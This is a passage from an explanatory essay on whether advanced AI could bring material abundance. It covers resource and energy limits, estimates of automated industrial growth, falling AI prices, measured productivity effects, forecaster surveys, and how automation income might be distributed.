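Some materials are harder to replace. Plants cannot grow without phosphorus, and Pueyo notes that about 70 per cent of known phosphate rock is in Morocco. Oil is the scarcest fuel. Binder estimates that people have extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and that the rest could not supply the energy for an economy five times as large built with today's methods. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate, so rapid growth would require switching to electricity from other sources.

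Recycling can supply most of the metal needed by an economy that has stopped growing. If recyclers recover 95 per cent of a metal each time products wear out, 60 per cent of the original stock is still in use after ten rounds. If they recover 99 per cent, about 90 per cent is still in use. But scrap cannot supply the additional metal that a growing economy needs. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the amount in buildings and machines would take roughly as much new copper as people have mined so far.

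### The entropy argument

In the 1970s the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen argued that physics sets a more fundamental limit. Entropy is roughly a measure of how dispersed energy and matter have become, and by the second law of thermodynamics it never falls in an isolated system. Industry turns concentrated fuel and ore into low-temperature heat and scattered waste. On this view, every car built today leaves later generations with less fuel and ore to use.

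The usual reply is that the Earth is not an isolated system. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) describes it as virtually a closed system, which exchanges energy with space but almost no matter. Sunlight can therefore power the gathering and reconcentration of scattered materials. Forests have recycled the same nutrients this way for hundreds of millions of years.

Georgescu-Roegen answered that matter wears away too, as when a tyre leaves rubber dust along the road, and that nobody can collect all of it. That is true in practice, but entropy itself adds little to the energy needed to recover scattered material. Ordinary rock contains about 50 parts of copper per million. The second law requires at least 0.4 megajoules to separate a kilogram of copper from such a mixture, not counting the energy to break chemical bonds. Binder puts the energy used to produce a kilogram of copper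 today at 37 megajoules, about ninety times as much. Better machines and more energy could overcome the main obstacle, which is crushing and processing all that rock.

Overuse of living resources is a more pressing environmental worry than entropy. People already catch some fish and fell some forests faster than they grow back. Machines that cost almost nothing to run would make it cheaper to catch the last remaining fish, so protecting these resources would depend even more on enforced limits.

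### Resources in space

Space contains far more energy and material than the Earth does. The sun gives off about 380 trillion terawatts, of which the Earth intercepts roughly one part in two billion. The asteroid belt has about as much mass as a billion years of iron-ore mining at today's rate, though most of it is rock. In a passage from Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, Demis Hassabis complains that people still talk about resource limits when "we're going to be mining asteroids" and solving nuclear fusion.

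Mining asteroids would require cheap launches of heavy equipment, machines that can dig in almost no gravity, refineries that work in a vacuum, and engines to move the product. Nobody has yet managed any of these at scale. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission took seven years and around a billion dollars to bring back about 120 grams of asteroid material in 2023. Capturing most of the sun's output would be far harder, requiring an enormous swarm of solar collectors, often called a Dyson sphere, and machines that could take apart asteroids or a small planet to build it.

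The seabed is a closer source. *Part 1* estimates that one zone of the Pacific holds 21 billion tonnes of metal-rich nodules, with more nickel and cobalt than all known reserves on land. Nobody had mined them commercially by 2025, mainly because governments had not agreed on the rules.

Energy brought down from space would still be subject to the heat limit, because it would turn into heat when people used it on Earth. Only people and industry located in space could use much more energy than that limit allows. Even there, exponential growth could not last forever. At 3 per cent a year, energy use would match the sun's entire output in about 1,000 years. After that, people would need other stars, and the volume of space they could reach would grow more slowly than any exponential because nothing travels faster than light.

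### Factories that build factories

The most optimistic forecasts rely on the loop Altman describes, in which robots build more robots. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, called this an "industrial explosion". They expected AI first to direct human workers, then to control robots that replaced them, and eventually to build with molecule-sized machines.

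Binder's *Part 1* estimates the speed of the robot stage from US government tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. He replaces all human labour with robots and computing, keeps every other production method the same, and works out which mix of industries could reproduce itself fastest. Machinery, metals and construction dominate that mix, which includes very few consumer goods.

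The table gives his estimates of how long this economy would take to double. They allow for poorer ores, more expensive energy and construction delays. "Emergency" capacity is the output that manufacturers say they could sustain in a national emergency.

| Doubling time | Factories at emergency capacity | Factories running every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| All output reinvested | 1.2 years | 9 months |
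| People consume part of it | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

The simple growth formula, with realistic American figures, gave growth of only about 2 per cent a year, even without human workers. Binder's economy grows much faster because it reinvests far more, runs its factories for longer hours and produces mostly capital goods. His estimates are therefore upper limits on how fast such an economy could grow, and a real one might be run differently.

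He also assumes that capable robots are cheap. A $30,000 robot that did $30-an-hour work around the clock would save about $260,000 a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Wages would fall as robots multiplied, so later robots would take longer to pay for themselves. But Binder calculates that the doubling time would be just over two years even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, assuming factories run at today's hours and everything is reinvested.

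The first few years would be slower, because today's economy has too few robots and too few of the machines that make them. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that total output would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Investors would bid up the price of machinery and materials, so physical goods would become more expensive at first. Binder thinks giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and that this would be possible within a decade or so of full automation.

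#### What could shorten the doubling time

Present factories suit a world in which labour is expensive and equipment lasts for decades. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* considers a world in which robots work for almost nothing. Companies could then remove everything that exists only for the comfort of human workers, and choose cheap equipment that wears out quickly.

*Part 4* applies the idea to solar power. Binder designs a panel that is closer to a sheet of agricultural plastic than to today's modules and only needs to last one year. With batteries and long transmission lines, the system would take about ten days to produce as much energy as was used to build it. After adding factories, transport and construction delays, he concludes that energy production could double in ten days to a month.

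Growth that fast could not last long, because an energy supply that started at today's level and doubled every three weeks would need panels covering all the land on Earth in about six months. The design also depends on parts that nobody makes at scale, and its panels use caesium and iodine, whose known reserves would run out at around 100 terawatts. The design is best read as evidence that the physics of energy would not limit an automated economy to today's pace of growth.

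#### What could lengthen it

Binder thinks that complicated products such as robots and computer chips might limit growth more than energy does, because they have long supply chains. Some commenters on *Part 1* expect chips to be the main bottleneck. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the equipment the economy needs, and that companies could make up for long delays by starting more factories earlier. Another commenter replies that this may not work for an industry as complex as chipmaking. The national tables can't show who is right, because they represent the whole industry as something that could simply be copied.

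Another commenter asks who would buy all the goods if output kept doubling. People might well prefer to consume more and invest less once they were comfortable. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, an interview with Binder, discusses why competition makes this choice unstable. In an example from *Part 1*, two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half. After two years, the first has about twice the output of the second. As with military spending, much of the extra output might then go towards keeping up with a rival rather than ending scarcity.

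The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables show what industries need but not whether robots will become good enough or whether governments will allow the construction.

### How past build-outs compare

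Robin Hanson estimates in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* (Overcoming Bias) that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every thousand years or so when they farmed, and every fifteen years in the industrial era. Each transition between these eras took less time than the previous economy took to double. Another transition that followed this pattern would take less than fifteen years, but two cases are very little to generalise from.

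Single industries have grown much faster than whole economies. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years. American factories built roughly 6,000 aircraft in 1939 and 96,000 in 1944.

| What grew | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|
| World economy, industrial era | 15 years |
| China's electricity generation, 2000 to 2010 | 6 years |
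| Robot production today | 3 years |
| World solar energy, at the 2025 rate | 2.6 years |
| American aircraft production, 1939 to 1944 | 15 months |
| Binder's automated economy, at full speed | 9 to 14 months |

The wartime case comes closest to Binder's estimate, but the aircraft industry grew by taking over car factories and drawing workers and aluminium from the rest of the economy. In an industrial explosion, every industry would have to expand at once, so there would be no other industries to draw from.

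Robot production shows how a shortage of a single part can slow a build-out. Epoch AI estimates that the supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, would limit humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. That is thirty times current output but far below the tens of millions of robots that Binder foresees within a few years of AI reaching human level. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond, but building new factories takes time.

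### Permits, mines and experiments

Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could build one in three to six months. But construction is often only part of the total time. A large new mine commonly takes more than a decade from discovery to production, with much of that spent on exploration, permits and finance. Robots could drill and survey faster, but they could not shorten the legally required period for public objections.

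Binder accepts that regulation would slow an industrial explosion but doubts that it would stop one, because a place that banned robots would lose business to its neighbours. This argument is more convincing for factories than for mines, since a copper deposit can't move to a more permissive country. It is also less convincing where one supplier controls an essential machine. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the equipment used to print the most advanced chips, so a few governments could slow chip production almost everywhere.

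Experiments can also cause delays. The batteries in Binder's solar design need their catalyst to last a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. Better theory or artificial ageing might predict whether it would last. Otherwise, researchers have to test it for a full year.

### What superhuman AI might not be able to do

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a Google DeepMind team, discusses such limits for "artificial superintelligence" (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. To give a sense of scale, the paper suggests a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem.

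Even that system would face much the same limits Amodei lists, including the time needed for experiments and construction. It could avoid a slow experiment only if it could simulate the experiment precisely enough. Some arrangements of matter may also be impossible to build with finite space and energy. Genewein and colleagues warn that progress far beyond human level would not guarantee cures for ageing, nanobots that reshape matter at will, Dyson spheres or a restored climate.

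The researchers don't claim that any of these feats is impossible. They think the known limits of physics and computation make it hard to predict whether a particular feat could be done. James Pethokoukis, who writes Faster, Please!, suspects from the warning that the researchers take such feats seriously, since Hassabis, their chief executive, talks about mining asteroids. But they can take a feat seriously without promising it, and nothing in the paper supports Hassabis's confidence.

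Instead of these feats, weak post-scarcity requires machines that can cheaply build houses, grow food, maintain power lines and care for patients. Genewein and colleagues exclude forecasts about general-purpose robots from their paper, so it offers little help in judging when such machines will arrive.

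## Measurements and forecasts: what AI has made cheaper so far and what is expected

Advanced AI does not exist yet, but companies have sold less capable systems for several years. The prices of these systems, and of the things people make with them, are the first direct evidence on whether AI can make goods cheap. AI itself has become much cheaper and has sped up some office work, but its effect on the prices of goods households buy is much harder to detect.

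### The price of AI output

Software developers who build on AI models pay by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. Measuring how fast that price has fallen is hard because buyers keep switching to better products, the same problem Nordhaus had with lamps.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for models that produce text and code. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of any given model fell by only about 7 per cent a year. Companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, and instead release better ones at similar prices. To count that improvement, Zhu estimated each model's capability from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests, and fitted an equation:

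log of price = constant + β × capability + month effect

β measures how much more sellers charge for extra capability, and the month effect shows how the price of equal capability changes over time. By this measure, the price per token fell by about 40 per cent a year. The average model on sale became slightly more expensive, so the entire fall came from models getting better.

Studies that follow the cheapest model able to reach a fixed score find much steeper price falls. Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions became 40 times cheaper each year. But price per token can mislead, because newer "reasoning" models use more tokens to write out long working before they answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplies token prices by the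 number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark, and finds that prices fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. In September 2026 Epoch AI also counted the full cost of completing a task and estimated a 13-fold annual fall.

| What stays fixed | Period | Price a year later of something that cost $100 |
|---|---|---|
| The model, per token (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | $93 |
| Capability, averaged over models on sale, per token (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | $60 |
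| Test score at the lowest cost, per task (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024 to November 2025 | $10 to $20 |
| Performance at the lowest cost, per task (Epoch AI) | since 2023 | $8 |
| Test score at the lowest cost, per token (Epoch AI) | three years to 2025 | 11 cents to $11 |

Part of the gap arises because a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model gets the steep fall, while Zhu's average gives little-used models as much weight as popular ones. For 56 models with 2025 usage figures from one marketplace, Zhu found that the quality-adjusted price fell by about 86 per cent over a year, or 95 per cent when popular models counted for more, which is in the same range as the per-task studies. The period matters too, since Zhu found no clear fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu's data can't show whether completed tasks became cheaper, because the only available counts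 of tokens per task date from the summer of 2026.

The best AI, however, has become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning. About half of the improvement in scores on the science questions came with higher spending. Buyers have also increased their total spending. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money pays for developing new models, but the increase also reflects a large demand rebound.

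### From a cheaper task to a finished product

AI ability is often measured by the length of the tasks that a model can complete 50 per cent of the time, based on how long they take a person. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that current models do tasks of that length for roughly 3 per cent of what a person would cost. It adds that this percentage has not risen as the tasks have become longer.

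When an AI model fails half the time, much of the potential saving is lost. For example, if a person charges $100 for a task, an AI attempt costs $3, checking the result takes $20 of someone's time, and the person redoes every failure, the average cost is $3 + $20 + $50, or $73. The AI attempt is 97 per cent cheaper than the person's work, but the finished task is only 27 per cent cheaper. If the model succeeded 95 per cent of the time, the average cost would fall to $28, of which $20 would be for checking.

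Reviewing code became a problem at the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025, the technology chief of this medium-sized software firm asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The firm measured output by merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes added to the shared program after review. Output nearly doubled in the tenth month.

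To find out how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues studied records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers took up AI tools at different times, the researchers could compare the change in each person's output after adoption with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, doubling after roughly nine months. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The pull requests also became larger, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

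Meanwhile, the number of requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more of the code than people did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse stayed flat, which is reassuring, but some faults take more than a few months to appear.

The developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the keenest might have improved anyway. The company also paid for unlimited AI use, and the gains were concentrated in newer code. He and colleagues therefore consider the results closer to an upper limit than to an industry average. They cite a study in which experienced open-source developers were 19 per cent slower with AI, and another in which Microsoft engineers produced about 40 per cent more pull requests in the weeks when they used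 AI most.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. The increases in coding and releases fit the bottleneck formula with an elasticity of 0.5. If coding makes up 36 per cent of the work behind a release, making it 2.8 times as productive allows about 1.3 times as many releases, because design, testing and review still take as long as before.

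The downloads are harder to interpret. The new programs may be no better than the old ones, or people may not have time to use more programs. Download counts also exclude software that companies write for their own use.

The share of firms reporting any profit effect from AI was also flat, according to McKinsey's August 2026 survey. The survey relies on self-reports, and profit is a poor measure of abundance. If every firm in an industry saves the same amount and they compete on price, customers receive the savings and profits don't change.

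Even the gains on single tasks depend on how researchers measure them. Korinek and colleagues use field trials and data from leading firms to put the present gain at 35 to 57 per cent per task done with AI. An estimate based on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, implies nearly a fivefold gain. A conversation can show how quickly AI drafted a document, but not how long someone then spent correcting it.

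Routine writing is probably the nearest equivalent to cheap light so far. Candelon and colleagues describe a study of more than three million job postings on a freelancing site. Within months of ChatGPT's release, demand for translation into Western European languages fell by about 30 per cent, and demand for formulaic text such as "About us" pages halved. They conclude that abundance destroyed the price of this work. The postings show only that clients hired fewer people, but a client who now generates such a page with AI pays almost nothing for it.

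### Whether physical goods have become cheaper

AI makes a physical good cheaper only if it lowers production costs and the seller passes on the saving. A large saving at one stage can have almost no effect on the shop price.

John Deere sells crop sprayers that use cameras and machine learning to target individual weeds. The company says its customers used 59 per cent less herbicide on average in 2024. If herbicide makes up 5 per cent of the cost of growing a crop, that cuts the farmer's costs by about 3 per cent. But American farmers receive only about 16 cents of each dollar that shoppers spend on food, so even if they passed on the whole saving, the shop price would fall by about half of 1 per cent. Ordinary price changes would hide a fall that small, so AI may already have made many goods slightly cheaper without anyone being able to measure it.

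Driverless taxis replace a whole worker rather than part of an input. They had not yet made rides cheaper for passengers in the spring of 2025, when the price-comparison company Obi found that an average ride in San Francisco cost about $20 with Waymo, the largest American operator, and under $16 with Uber. Waymo's price may have reflected a shortage of driverless cars as much as the cost of running them, in which case it should fall as fleets grow.

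Robots are common only in factories. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024. Most repeat movements that an engineer has programmed, as factory robots have done for decades, so little of the savings from them comes from recent AI. On building sites, robots mostly do single jobs such as marking out floor plans or drilling ceilings. Few homes have anything more capable than a robot vacuum cleaner. The company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid in October 2025, but it planned to have human operators guide the robot remotely through chores it had not learned, so those chores would still have a labour cost.

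Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, expects a similar gap within scientific research. It predicts "increasingly abundant" digital services, knowledge and analysis by 2030, but proportionally less progress in anything physical. It adds that abundant digital work would give people strong reasons to speed up the physical steps.

### Shortages caused by the AI build-out

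AI data centres make digital output cheap, but they have also made some physical goods more expensive. AI servers need large amounts of memory, and in 2025 the few companies that make most of the world's memory chips shifted production towards chips for these servers. Memory prices rose sharply, which raised costs for makers of phones and personal computers. In December 2025 Micron, one of the largest producers, announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand.

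Electricity may be a longer-lasting constraint. Candelon and colleagues cite International Energy Agency (IEA) figures showing that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before, and are on course to use about 950 by 2030. That increase is slightly more than France uses in a year. Data centres still use less than 2 per cent of the world's electricity, but they are concentrated in a few places. The IEA expects that by the end of the decade, those in the United States will use more electricity than the country's producers of aluminium, steel, cement and chemicals combined.

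Waits for grid connections, gas turbines and transformers hold back data centre builders more than fuel does, and the IEA says these delays already limit its higher growth scenarios. Water is another constraint in dry regions. At the top of the projected range, data centres in Texas could use 399 billion gallons a year by 2030, up from 49 billion in 2025.

Candelon and colleagues, who include two managers at a private equity firm, argue from this that AI moves scarcity around without ending it. They have a point for now, but people can make more of most of the things in short supply. Factories can build transformers, and companies outside China could refine more gallium, a metal used in chips, although China now refines about 99 per cent of it. Epoch AI estimates that raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year and that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The shortages are therefore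 better evidence of the cost of building fast than of what would stay scarce in the end.

### What the public and economists expect by 2030

Korinek and colleagues compared their scenarios for 2030 with the expectations of 10,980 American adults, whom they surveyed in August 2026. Among other things, they asked when AI would be able to do various tasks as well as a skilled professional.

| Task | AI can do it already | AI will do it by 2030 | AI will never do it |
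|---|---|---|---|
| Write routine business emails and documents | 53% | 75% | 19% |
| Build a working software product | 24% | 58% | 27% |
| Run a small online business with no employees | 19% | 52% | 32% |
| Make a Nobel-level scientific discovery | 12% | 39% | 40% |

The median respondent expected people to use AI for 40 per cent of the work it could do, and expected it to cut the time for a suitable task by about a third. About 30 per cent of respondents expected no time saving, while 49 per cent expected AI to at least halve the time. The median respondent thought that a worker who lost a job to AI would need about eight months to find one in a new occupation, compared with three months for an ordinary job search.

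The researchers put each person's answers into their economic model, along with their own assumptions about everything the survey didn't ask. The median result was an American GDP 8.6 per cent higher in 2030 than it would be without AI, and the middle half of the results ran from 3 to 19 per cent. Respondents didn't forecast GDP themselves. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions the calculation needed, so the result leaves out most of those who were unsure.

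The public's answers imply a gain similar to those that banks and consultants forecast in 2023. Goldman Sachs, for example, expected AI to add about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker. Neither forecast assumes that robots take over physical work, so neither can be used to predict when food or housing might become cheap.

### What AI researchers and forecasters expect

In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They gave a 50 per cent chance that, by 2047, unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A similar survey a year earlier had given the same chance by 2060.

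Other respondents, asked about occupations instead of tasks, gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled view and that their answers depended heavily on the wording.

Respondents to the survey also estimated how good or bad the long-run effects of such machines would be. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, and the average was 9 per cent. When asked separately about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, which is closer to the irreversibility claim, they gave a median answer of 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. About 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part, and expertise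 in building AI systems doesn't make someone an expert on catastrophes. Still, the answers show that concern about permanent loss is common among people who work on the technology.

Professional forecasters have been less worried. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, to exchange arguments for months. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. The institute defined extinction as a population below 5,000, so lock-in under a permanent dictatorship would not count.

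The institute has since set up a regular panel of about 340 experts, including economists, computer scientists and people from industry and policy. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked the experts to predict which description the panel would choose in 2030 as the most accurate. In the rapid case, AI would outperform any human software engineer and do years of research in days or weeks. On average, the experts expected 23 per cent of the panel to choose the rapid case and 28 per cent to choose the slow case, in which AI would be a useful assistant with limited effects on society.

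### Why better test scores need not mean cheaper goods

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks. In a 2022 forecasting exercise, superforecasters and experts estimated how AI would perform on three standard tests and when it would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On average, superforecasters gave the results that later occurred a probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave them 24.6 per cent. Superforecasters put the chance of a gold-medal performance by 2025 at about 2 per cent, and AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved one that year.

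This record is a good reason to doubt confident claims that AI will not be able to do some mental task for decades. It is weaker evidence about the economy, partly because physical production takes time and partly because benchmarks differ from much paid work. A benchmark question contains everything the model needs and has an answer that a computer can check, while much paid work involves working out what a client wants and noticing what is missing. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

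Some benchmark progress may also be misleading, because a model can score well if the test questions were in its training data. Zhu examined nine of the benchmarks that link older and newer models and found signs consistent with this problem in six. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models but lowered most estimates of how fast prices had fallen. The price of useful AI work may therefore have fallen more slowly than the test scores suggest.

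## Income experiments and ownership: who would receive the abundance

Cheap goods help only people who have money to spend. A household can get income by working, by owning something that pays, such as shares or a building, or by receiving transfers from a government, a charity or relatives. Most adults live mainly on wages. If machines did nearly all work at lower cost, people would have to live on assets or transfers instead. Weak post-scarcity would therefore depend on who owned the machines and whether the owners had to share the proceeds.

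### When a wage no longer supports a worker

People can still find work when machines are better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by hiring him, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. This principle, which economists call comparative advantage, sets no lower limit on the wage. If a robot can do the typing for 50 cents an hour, nobody will pay the secretary much more than that, which is too little to live on.

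Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* argues that people will nevertheless stay employed, because three centuries of labour-saving machines have not reduced the total number of jobs and because people like dealing with people. In the discussion Patel hosted, Imas likewise notes that the economist David Ricardo feared mass unemployment in the 1820s. Machines did take over the jobs Ricardo had in mind, but the share of Americans of prime working age who have a job is now close to its highest ever. This history is a good reason to doubt that the next few AI models will end paid work, but it is weaker evidence about advanced AI, because every earlier machine left plenty of tasks that only people could do.

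In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth to fall back on or owe more than they own, and that about 42 per cent held no shares in 2022.

### Why inequality could keep growing

Trammell and Patel think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past when he argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. As owners added machines faster than the workforce grew, returns fell and wages rose, which checked the growth of inequality.

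Full automation would remove that correction, and nearly all income would go to owners. Inequality is usually measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from wealth, and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher, and suggest 0.95 as an illustration, because poorer families' wealth is mostly in their homes, which robot factories don't need. The highest income figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

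The gap could then keep widening. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 10 per cent a year. One reinvests nine-tenths of its income and the other reinvests half. After fifty years the first is about six and a half times as rich as the second, which can't close the gap by working harder. Large investors can also buy stakes in private companies that are closed to small savers. Private firms now hold 19 per cent of American corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000.

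Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income could rise a great deal but doubts that it would reach 100 per cent. Investors keep adding machines only while the return covers wear, obsolescence and the reward they want for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and investors want a 3 per cent reward, the return must stay above 33 per cent forever for capital to keep growing relative to labour. Otherwise, capital's share of income might level off at 70 or 80 per cent.

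The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, thinks Trammell and Patel worry about the wrong thing. Their argument assumes that humans still own the capital and courts still enforce their claims, even though AI systems do everything better, including investing. If those assumptions held, he would be happy for other people to own galaxies if he had a thousand times what he has now. He accepts, though, that great wealth tends to become political power. For weak post-scarcity, too, inequality matters mainly through that power, since a billionaire's extra wealth would not leave anyone else with less to eat.

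### How much redistribution it would take

*How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), a Marginal Revolution post by Tabarrok on his own paper, argues that AI will require less redistribution than most people expect, because workers can receive a smaller share of a larger economy and still earn as much as before.

Take an economy with $100 of output, of which workers receive $60. Without AI it grows by 2 per cent a year, so after ten years output is $122 and workers receive $73. Now suppose AI raises growth to 10 per cent while cutting labour's share to 22.9 per cent, the most extreme of Tabarrok's three cases. Output reaches $259 and workers receive $59. They need another $14 to be as well off as they would have been without AI, which is 5.3 per cent of the larger output. In general:

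transfer needed = 60% × (output without AI ÷ output with AI) − labour's share with AI

The first three rows of the table are his cases. In the fourth, there is no paid work. The last column applies a more generous standard, under which workers keep their old 60 per cent share.

| After ten years | Growth per year | Labour's share | Transfer to match income without AI | Transfer to keep a 60% share |
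|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI displaces few tasks | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% of GDP | 3.4% of GDP |
| AI also creates new tasks | 4.1% | 51.4% | none | 8.6% |
| AI displaces three-quarters of labour income | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% | 37.1% |
| No paid work | 10% | 0% | 28% | 60% |

Tabarrok's arithmetic is right, and it shows that compensating workers is hardest when growth is slow and AI displaces many of them. But he counts workers as compensated if they have as much as they would have had without AI. In the third row, workers who receive the 5.3 per cent meet that standard with 22 per cent more than today, while owners keep more than four times what they have now. The one-morning working week needed a sixfold rise in income, and these workers would be no closer to it than under ordinary growth. Giving them their old share of the gains would take 37 per cent of GDP, which is more than rich countries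 now raise in tax on average. Much of the disagreement between Tabarrok and those who fear extreme inequality comes from this choice between compensating workers and preserving their share of the gains.

If growth lasts, the transfer needed to match the income people would have had without AI shrinks over time as a share of GDP. With no paid work at all, it falls from 28 per cent after ten years to 13 per cent after twenty and 6 per cent after thirty.

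The totals also hide losses among particular workers. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, total labour income holds steady by 2030, but restoring the pay of cognitive occupations would take about 9 per cent of GDP. Tabarrok replies that much of the adjustment would happen as accountants retired and young people trained as nurses instead. He adds that governments have found large sums before. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 per cent of GDP in 2020, and when Britain abolished slavery it paid compensation worth roughly 5 per cent of GDP. That compensation went to the slaveowners, though, and the people they had enslaved got nothing, so the precedent shows that a state can afford to compensate people who have influence over it.

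### States that live on resource income

Some governments already receive large revenues from industries that need few workers, mostly oil. Their record is the closest thing to evidence of how a state might treat people whose work it doesn't need.

Norway puts its oil revenue into a state fund worth roughly $2 trillion, or about $350,000 per resident. A rule lets the government spend about 3 per cent of the fund a year, or some $10,000 per resident, and most of that pays for public services. Alaska has saved part of its oil income since the 1970s and has paid every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000.

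In Equatorial Guinea, oil production grew rapidly in the 1990s and income per person became one of the highest in Africa. But a 2006 survey found about three-quarters of the population in poverty. The same president has ruled since 1979, and in 2017 a French court convicted his son, the vice-president, of embezzlement.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, argued that such cases follow a pattern in which a government with oil money doesn't need to tax its citizens, so they have less influence over it, and it can buy support or pay for repression. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over much longer periods and found no sign that oil had made them less democratic. Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect appears only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil income that had previously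 gone to foreign companies. The statistical evidence is contested, but few researchers dispute that Norway benefited from having good institutions before it found oil.

Weak accountability doesn't always leave people poor, but rulers who can't lose an election decide who shares in the wealth. Qatar's rulers give citizens free schooling, free health care and well-paid public jobs. But only about one resident in eight is a citizen, and migrant workers get few of these benefits.

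Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this history to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). States and companies invest in people's health and education partly because they need productive workers and taxpayers. If AI supplied the work and the revenue, they would lose that incentive, and powerful actors might neglect people as some oil states do. Drago and Laine want to spread AI that makes individuals more productive, and to strengthen democratic institutions before the incentive weakens.

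The comparison with oil holds only in part. One difference is encouraging, because the leading AI companies are mostly in countries with established courts and elections, as Norway was when it found oil. Two others are worrying. AI companies can build their next data centre in another country, while oil deposits can't be moved. Norway and Alaska have also always needed their people. Most adults there still work, and Norwegians still pay high taxes on their wages, so neither place shows whether a state would keep sharing once it could do without them. Even the harshest oil regimes have needed human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. AI could replace them, which would weaken people's hold on government in ways that oil never did.

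### Experiments with unconditional money

Trials of cash payments test a different link, namely what people do when money arrives without conditions.

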